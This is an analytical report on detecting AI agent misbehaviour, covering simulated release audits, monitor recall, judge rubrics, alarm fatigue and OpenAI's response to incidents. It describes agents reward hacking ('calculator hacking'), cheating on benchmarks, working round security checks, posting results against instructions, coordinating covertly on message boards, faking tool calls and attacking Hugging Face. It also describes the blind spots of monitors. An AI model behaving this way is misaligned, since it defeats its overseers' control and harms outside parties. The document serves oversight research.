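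The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among the forbidden-content categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have provoked misbehaviour before, got 7 of 13. The results were closer when smaller changes were included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

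A much simpler forecast, which assumes that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last one, did about as well overall as the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other nine.

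Comparing the two methods only on large changes favours the simulation, because the baseline always forecasts no change and is bound to do badly there. Nobody knows before the release which categories will change, either. Still, a company deciding whether to release a model mostly wants warning of large changes. The baseline can never give that warning, while the simulation can, though it also gives some false ones.

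### Conversations that do not look like tests

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues compared real and simulated traffic with ordinary tests, using GPT-5.2.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
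| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in ability tests |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The ordinary tests were easy to recognise, often from their format, such as an exam-style question. The close match between real and simulated traffic removes one reason to distrust the forecasts, at least for GPT-5.2, though newer models may be more likely to treat traffic as a test. The forecasts could still be inaccurate, because a simulation can reproduce the model's working conditions badly even when the model doesn't identify it as a test.

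### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 developed a habit of using its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and considers it a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training by doing something its developers did not intend. A dashboard that counted tool errors might not have shown this behaviour, because using the browser as a calculator does not necessarily cause an error.

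Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. They later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so the audit would have revealed it before launch. This is encouraging because no grader for calculator hacking existed when GPT-5.1 came out. But the result covers one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect, and the researchers call it "limited positive evidence" of the audit's sensitivity.

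The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong even though a grader for it existed. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall by about 85% with GPT-5.4, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was off by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through a different system from the one that serves users. OpenAI has since corrected this.

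### What a clean audit assumes

The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues had predicted that none would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at that threshold would appear about 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the chance that at least one of them would appear fewer than ten times is at most 10 × 0.5%, or 5%.

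This calculation assumes that the audit always detects a kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times, but that ability is what is in question. If a new behaviour were as common as calculator hacking was in GPT-5.4, the sample would contain about 250 examples. If the audit classified them all as normal browsing, the calculation would still give the same reassuring result.

The audit also covered only misalignment. A fondness for goblins spread through the same series of models, but it was not misalignment by the audit's definition, and users and employees were the ones who noticed it. The auditor's instructions determine what counts as a finding, even when the search is otherwise open-ended.

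The method can also miss failures because they are rare. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues warn about a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Such a failure has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 1 million conversations, and if it did appear, the audit would have to identify it from a single example.

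To simulate agents, OpenAI also had to supply their tools' responses. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm OpenAI wants to forecast, so the company had another model imitate the tools. It tried this on about 120,000 runs by coding agents that its employees had used. When the imitating model had access to the original run, the code and past tool responses, a model asked to pick the real run from each pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. This suggests that realistic simulation of agents is possible. However, the calculator-hacking result and the comparison with the previous-rate baseline both come from chat traffic.

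Old conversations also reflect what older models could do. If a new model can work alone for days, few of the conversations it replays will contain a task that long.

### A long-running model whose failures the tests missed

OpenAI's long-running internal model, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, also misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying and sometimes got round it.

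In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The public benchmark it was working on asks participants to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and made a public submission, despite restrictions meant to prevent outside access. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check.

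OpenAI's controls had mostly judged one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. This can fail, as it does with the refund agent. Correcting a delivery date is a normal task, the eligibility check is compulsory, and a refund is allowed after a positive result. An agent that does all three in that order passes every check on single steps, including a coded rule that requires the eligibility check before a refund. A monitor can detect the fault only by connecting the new date with the refund it made possible. OpenAI concluded that it also had to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

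The company paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session. It then restored limited access.

### What the replay of the new safeguards can show

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the new safeguards are better at catching the kinds of failure that prompted them.

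The replay provides much less evidence about other kinds of behaviour. OpenAI chose the situations because it already knew that something had gone wrong in them, and the same failures had guided the new tests and safeguards. A monitor could do very well on such a set and still miss a kind of behaviour that nobody had noticed the first time. OpenAI also notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same action again in the replays, partly because the company could not perfectly reconstruct each environment.

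The severity ratings also warrant some caution. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command happened to time out before it ran, but a reviewer who wants to know how the model behaves should probably care more about the attempt than the outcome.

### Whether monitored use found the failures or only the visible ones

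On a favourable reading, the process worked. Fixed tests missed the failures, a small group of users and monitors found them, and OpenAI paused the model before wider use. The company reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first several weeks after it restored access. No test suite could have covered every way a persistent model might behave, so some failures had to be found through use.

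A more sceptical reading is that OpenAI found the failures that were easy to see. A public submission is hard to miss, and six later record-setting entries to the benchmark cited this one. The model's comments to the user and its reasoning both mentioned its workaround for the security check. A workaround that the model didn't mention would have been harder to catch, and any that went undetected would be missing from OpenAI's account.

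A separate incident that summer gives the sceptics some support. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately but found ways to leave messages for one another. The first message dates from 12 May. One team saw some of this later that month, but OpenAI uncovered its full extent only after a security alert on 19 July. When the company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common as the run went on. By then its staff knew what to look for and had used that knowledge to improve the monitor's recall.

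This was partly a failure of coverage, since OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests where the worst behaviour took place. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. That may well be right, but OpenAI now has the benefit of hindsight about this kind of behaviour, which it will not have when a new kind appears.

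Monitored use is clearly worth having, because it found serious failures that tests had missed. But the sceptical reading is the better guide to what may remain, because a list of discovered failures can't be used to estimate what share of all failures was found. One test would be to plant a new kind of behaviour without telling the people or models doing the audit, and see whether they find it.

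### Searching for clusters and differences

Some researchers look for new behaviour by grouping similar actions, which does not require a description of the fault. A program turns the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups steps with similar embeddings into clusters. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that can do this for millions of steps without a language model reading each one, which makes it far cheaper to run than a judge. A language model names each cluster from a small sample of its steps.

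In the simplest version of Taxi, each new step joins the nearest existing cluster. Altered delivery dates would therefore probably join a cluster of ordinary order corrections and go unnoticed. Dar warns that an old set of clusters can force "a stale lens on new data".

Comparing groups of runs can make such behaviour stand out. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, summarise each action, place the summaries on a two-dimensional map and calculate, for each point on it,

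difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

If the shop's new agent altered delivery dates in 2% of its actions and the old one almost never did, that part of the map would show a clear difference, and a person could read a few examples. If both versions did it equally often, the difference would be close to zero.

Zhong and colleagues used this method to discover a previously unknown loophole in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that has been removed from a project. Some agents were copying the original code from the project's saved history. After the benchmark's maintainers closed the loophole, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The researchers also rediscovered known forms of cheating on two other benchmarks. The table shows the average number of actions a reviewer had to read before reaching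 the first confirmed case.

| Benchmark | Random order | Order suggested by Hodoscope |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 6 | 1 |
| ImpossibleBench | 91 | 4 |
| SWE-bench | 29 | 3 |

These are large savings, but the behaviours were fairly common, with even the rarest making up about 1% of the actions in its group. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster, so the method would be unlikely to find an agent that deleted one customer's account history each month. They report no precision or recall because the tool suggests actions for people to examine and does not label them as faults.

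Looking for the most unusual actions worked less well. A standard outlier-detection method needed 87 actions to find the first case on SWE-bench, three times as many as reading at random, even though the researchers had tuned it using the correct answers. Agents do many odd but harmless things, and a new form of cheating can be ordinary within the group of runs that uses it.

This kind of search was still needed even with a strong judge. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking through the project history on SWE-bench, and the judge labelled the action "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the loophole.

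*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for the open-ended part as well. Some models read a sample of runs and propose patterns, and others test each pattern against every run. In one set of exam questions, 94 of the 112 wrong answers that used Python came from code that ran without errors but applied the wrong mathematics. A count of code errors would have missed those 94. Experts who used the system's reports to improve an agent raised its score by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for the next-best system.

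The reports are useful for improving agents, but they may miss rare faults, because a pattern absent from the first sample is unlikely to be proposed or tested. Manglik and colleagues also measured what share of known patterns each system found. They caution that this measure is not independent, because they built the list of known patterns from the systems' own findings, so a pattern that every system missed would not lower any system's score.

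### Recall on unfamiliar kinds of fault

Researchers have measured the recall of trained anomaly detectors, but mostly on faults like the ones they learned from. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors, needless steps and failures to stop into good trajectories, and trained a small model on the results. It caught 82.5% of the faults in new trajectories, while models of similar size without this training caught between 28% and 70%. A version trained without any tasks from simulated physical environments also did well on those tasks, which shows that the detector can cope with an unfamiliar setting, but the test used the same three kinds of fault.

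Other impressive results also leave open whether monitoring can find new kinds of behaviour. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports recall of 86% to 92% on outside collections of real failures, but those collections may consist largely of familiar kinds of fault. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) tested an activation probe that looks for signs of an attack hidden in the text a model is processing. The probe separated attacked from clean records almost perfectly, even when the attack used wording withheld from training. The paper cautions that this may reflect regularities in how the benchmark was built, and a reworded attack is still the same kind of attack.

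*StepShield* (2026) comes closest to testing a judge on unseen kinds of fault. It removed all examples of one category of harmful behaviour from the judge's instructions, then measured how often the judge still caught that category early. It did this for each category in turn, and the score fell by only 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs rely on, the score fell by 0.04, to 0.55. Fixed rules scored 0.12 on these attacks.

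This is a good sign for judges, which can evidently apply a general idea of harm to cases that their instructions do not illustrate. But the model behind the judge was almost certainly trained on text about supply-chain attacks, so they were missing only from its instructions. No study here measures recall on behaviour that was entirely new to the detector. The score of 0.55 also means that the judge failed to catch many of these attacks early, even though security engineers have known about this kind of attack for years.

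### Adding a discovery to the judge

When someone discovers a new behaviour, the obvious response is to add it to the judge's instructions. Zhong and colleagues tried this with six examples of cheating they had found on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. They set each judge's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate and measured the share of cheating it caught with and without the examples.

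| Judge | Recall without the examples | Recall with the examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 86% | 58% |

The examples helped GPT-4.1 but made the strongest judge much worse at finding the kind of behaviour they illustrated. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the judge may have focused on those patterns and relied less on its broader reasoning. An operator could avoid this by leaving the general judge's instructions unchanged and adding a separate grader for each newly discovered behaviour, as OpenAI does in its simulations, although each extra grader adds to the cost.

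## Whether a warning leads to action

A separate grader for altered delivery dates doesn't help the shop if nobody reads its findings. The monitor has to detect the fault, record it under a category that somebody uses, and alert a person or program that can intervene. The recipient then has to act. As with the conditions for an alarm, multiplying the chances of these steps gives the chance that a fault leads to action.

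Suppose the shop's monitor notices 80% of faults, records 90% of those usefully and alerts someone to 90% of the ones it records, and staff act on half of the alerts. About 32% of faults then lead to action. A judge that noticed every fault would raise that to 41%. Keeping the old judge but getting staff to act on 90% of alerts would raise it to 58%. If any of the other three rates is zero, improving the judge makes no difference.

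### A judge with no connection to the gate

The food-ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied came close to that extreme. It takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin, and should place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it. A program generated test conversations, or rounds, by choosing a scenario, a language and a length of five to nine customer turns. A language-model judge then passed or failed each round on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note describing a suspected bug.

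The gate failed a round only if the agent crashed, returned no reply or did not pass a hard-coded check, so a low score from the judge could not fail a round.

People read the conversations and tool calls in full to find out what the gate had missed. In one batch they identified nine recurring patterns of fault, of which the gate had caught two. In a batch of 100 rounds they confirmed 23 distinct defects, none of which the gate had caught. Because these numbers are small, the first result is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 6% to 55%, and the second with anything up to 14%.

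The two results may also overlap, because the first batch (rounds 166 to 196) looks like part of the second (rounds 166 to 265). If it is, the gate passed every round in both, and something other than the gate, perhaps the judge's log of low scores, must have captured the two patterns.

In a larger set of 220 rounds, the judge wrote a bug note on 125, but the gate failed none of them.

| What the judge's note described | Notes | Filed under brand voice | Failed by the gate |
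|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation and other guardrails | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Contents of the cart | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Knowledge or use of tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |

In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, each time because the agent had returned no reply. In another 144 rounds, the agent replied and the judge wrote a note, and the gate passed all of them. An operator watching the gate would have noticed outages but learned very little about what the agent did when it was running.

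### How a confirmation fault became "brand voice"

In one scenario, the customer mentions that they have just realised they are allergic to dairy, then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy first. The judge had no category for allergies or confirmations, and it classified cases like this under brand voice.

People found 30 recurring patterns, and half of them had no category in the rubric. Of those 15, eight involved keeping track of the order, three involved guardrails such as the confirmation step, two involved recovering from a change of plan, and two involved safety. Brand voice was the loosest of the three available labels, so the judge put nearly everything under it, including 113 of the 114 notes about confirmations and carts.

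A wrong label can send a report to the wrong people. If an agent is placing unconfirmed orders but the problem is reported as a fall in brand-voice scores, someone would probably rewrite the agent's phrasing, which would not stop the orders.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the rubric needs the missing categories before these notes can affect the gate's decision. Based on their own counts, however, the categories seem to matter more for repairing the agent than for blocking bad rounds. A gate that failed every round the judge labeled "brand voice" would have stopped 121 of the 125 rounds with notes, even though most of the labels were wrong.

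It would also have stopped more than half of all rounds, and many of those may have been sound. The judge wrote notes on 57% of rounds, while in a separate sample of 80, two human annotators between them marked 16 (20%) as defective. If the two samples are comparable, at least about two thirds of the notes concerned rounds that neither annotator would have marked as defective. The researchers did not check the 125 notes against human labels, and they sorted them by theme with a keyword search. Their conclusion that the judge "routinely detects" these defects is therefore less well supported than their finding that the gate could not respond to them, which follows directly from the program's code and logs.

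The percentages come from one agent, one brand and one judge, so they may not carry over to other products. The generator also produced unusually many cancellations and complicated dietary requests. These tend to cause the faults that the gate was worst at catching, so the gate would probably do somewhat better with real customers. A single analyst labelled the 100-round batch. In a later batch, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second check confirmed only 85 of them.

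Even so, 14 new patterns appeared in that later batch, and several were old faults that had returned after the developers fixed them. Zhang and colleagues consider automated judging best suited to catching such returning faults, but the gate did not catch these.

### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had a working alarm before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had begun leaving each other messages on an improvised message board. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, describes what its staff saw and its monitors detected.

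| Date | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Leaders handling the July incident still did not know that the board existed |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
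| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the agents had overloaded a shared service | Responders took the service offline and made repairs, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts | Responders stopped the runs and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

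Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI saw the alert of 27 June but failed to act on it. The tool detected the activity and alerted people, who investigated and correctly identified both the test and the message board. Two weeks later, on 11 July, the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

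OpenAI's report does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it contains no reasoning from any OpenAI employee, which would be most useful for this decision. One plausible explanation is that scanning a network looks normal in a test of hacking. An engineer checking for an outside attacker may stop investigating after finding that the company's own test is responsible. OpenAI acknowledges that novel behaviour by agents doesn't always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incidents. If that contributed to the decision, the fault resembles the one in the coffee agent's case, where people saw the behaviour but had no suitable category for it.

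Pressure to keep testing is another possibility. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. This is evidence about the company's priorities, but not about what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June.

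The response on 5 July was more forceful but still incomplete. An outage prompted it, so in this case a plain uptime measure led to more action than a specific security alert had. Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. They removed the agents' credentials and fixed the known weakness, and rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board. But the leaders in charge did not know about the board or understand what communication between the agents meant, and they treated the problem as a security breach in one service.

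On 8 July the agents set up a new board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that more than 50 agents had joined it within a few hours and posted over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping the tests on 27 June, or keeping them stopped after 5 July, would probably have prevented most of this.

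Staff did stop the runs on 19 July, but they began at 17:37 UTC, five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### Whether the absent monitors would have stopped it

OpenAI attributes part of the failure to safeguards that it uses elsewhere but had not applied to these tests. It had switched some of them off because testers can't measure how capable a model is if it refuses dangerous tasks. After the incident, the company tried the safeguards on ExploitGym or on records of what the agents had done.

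| Absent safeguard | What it normally does | OpenAI's result after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers | Detect and block dangerous hacking tasks | Would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe |
| Production instructions and software setup | Steer the model away from harmful actions | Attempts to compromise outside systems could fall to under 1% of their earlier rate |
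| Auto-review | Has another model check sensitive tool calls before they run | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Reasoning monitors | Look for misbehaviour in the agent's written reasoning and actions | Would have alerted the security team over a day before the breach |

The classifier result is weak evidence that OpenAI would have noticed anything wrong. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack software, so a classifier that looks for hacking will flag agents that do the test properly as well as agents that attack another company. If nearly every run had set off an alarm, on-call staff would have learned only that they were running ExploitGym, which they already knew on 27 June. The change in instructions and setup helps because it makes the behaviour rarer, even if nobody detects it.

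Auto-review and the reasoning monitors are more relevant to this question. A reasoning monitor would probably have found something, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. According to OpenAI's blog post on the incident, one wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token" and that this was arguably unauthorised. A monitor could have flagged this as suspicious without a rubric item about message boards.

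The claim is still a judgement made after the event. It applies to the monitor OpenAI was running in late August, whose recall had improved with hindsight, not the one it had in early July. OpenAI also describes the auto-review results as preliminary and doesn't say how many runs it tested.

OpenAI's two accounts of the incident do not report a false-alarm rate for these checks either. The rate matters because the test was so large. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. If 20,000 of them had behaved acceptably and the monitor had falsely flagged 0.1%, staff would have received 20 false alerts along with the real ones, and reviewing those 20 at half an hour each would have taken ten hours.

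The agents also tampered with the records that a monitor might read. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some faked tool calls, all on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a separate log, but the outside investigators did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

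An alert a day before the breach would have left ample time to stop the runs, even at the pace of 19 July. It is more doubtful that staff would have stopped them, since they had let the test continue after receiving a correct alert two weeks before the breach. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The OpenAI blog post published the same day says they "should have", which seems fairer.

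### How people respond to alarms

Hospital monitors have long sounded too often. Nurses who hear many alarms that need no response may become slower to answer the next one, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) tested for this in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. They filmed 210 hours of care in an intensive care unit and on an ordinary ward, reviewed the alarms from the patients' monitors, and timed the nurses' responses.

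In one observational study, about 87% of clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward required no action. In both places, nurses responded more slowly the more such alarms they had been exposed to in the previous two hours. Other things may have contributed, since a nurse whose patients set off many alarms may also have more to do. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people learn from experience that an alarm is usually false.

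The ward's alarms were about as precise as those of the judge that caught 8 of 10 faulty runs and raised about 1,000 false alerts. Even if an operator calculates that reading all 1,008 alerts is worthwhile, reviewers may be closing them after a glance by the third week. It is therefore optimistic to plan as if reviewers will spend the time a careful reading of each alert needs.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid, can make a monitor harmful when it fails to report a problem. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students carry out a simulated flight task in which they watched instruments for certain events. Some worked alone, and others had a computer aid that usually told them when an event had occurred. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for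 students who worked alone and faced the same events. Students also followed wrong advice from the aid when accurate instruments contradicted it.

The coffee company's staff may have been in a similar position. A gate that passes every round gives people a reason to stop reading conversations, which was how the staff found the faults. Neither experiment involved engineers supervising AI agents, so the effects may well differ in size for them. Alarm fatigue also seems a poor explanation for 27 June, since the responders investigated the alert and understood where it came from, but needed a rule about what to do next.

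### Rules for pausing and tests of the response

OpenAI has since written such a rule. Its reasoning monitors now feed a system meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

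On 27 June, on-call staff could let the run continue because nothing required them to stop it. Under the new rule, a responder who receives a severe alert needs a reason to let a run continue. This is probably the most useful change in the plan, but it applies only if somebody rates the alert as severe. Network scanning in a hacking test might not be rated severe. Unauthorised coordination between agents should be, since OpenAI lists it as a possible trigger in the severity scale it was still developing in August.

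The rule will also be harder to follow if false alarms are common. Each one either halts an expensive experiment or requires someone to rule it out within half an hour, and people who have dismissed 19 false alerts will be tempted to dismiss the twentieth quickly. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a run automatically if nobody answers the page. These would help when an engineer sleeps through the page, but not when an engineer answers it and makes the wrong decision.

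Few of the remedies have been through a direct test.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Add rubric categories for order state, guardrails, recovery and safety | Untested; Zhang and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis |
| Let those categories and the judge's bug notes fail the gate | Untested, and its false-alarm rate is unknown |
| Run reasoning monitors on tests as well as on coding agents | OpenAI tested its monitors on records of the incident that helped to improve them |
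| Require a pause unless staff can show that an alert is false | OpenAI adopted it, but its August report gives no results |
| Interrupt a run automatically | Wang, Pei and colleagues found that it prevented most unsafe operations in their small test tasks |

Zhang and colleagues propose testing their remedy by adding the missing categories, having the judge grade a batch that people have already labelled, and measuring how much of the shortfall disappears. They expect better labels but little improvement in catching faults that depend on several turns, such as an order confirmation that refers to an offer made three messages earlier. They suggest catching those faults by showing the judge how the cart and the open offer changed during the conversation, but they have not tested either remedy.

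Acting on a warning causes more disruption in some products than in others. The shop can hold a suspicious refund for an hour with almost no harm, so it can tolerate fairly frequent mistakes by its gate. A coffee customer is waiting at the counter, and the company would soon have to remove a gate that stopped 57% of orders. It could start with the faults that ordinary code can check, such as an order placed without a confirmation, and send the judge's other notes to a person.

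Companies can also use drills to test how staff respond to alerts. A safety team could plant a harmless imitation of misbehaviour in a running test, without telling anyone on call, and record how long it takes someone to pause the run. This would measure all four steps at once, including the decision that failed on 27 June. A convincing result would need a fair number of drills, because even if staff paused the run in 20 out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. OpenAI plans automated probes to test whether its technical controls work, but its report describes no equivalent exercise for the people who receive the alerts.
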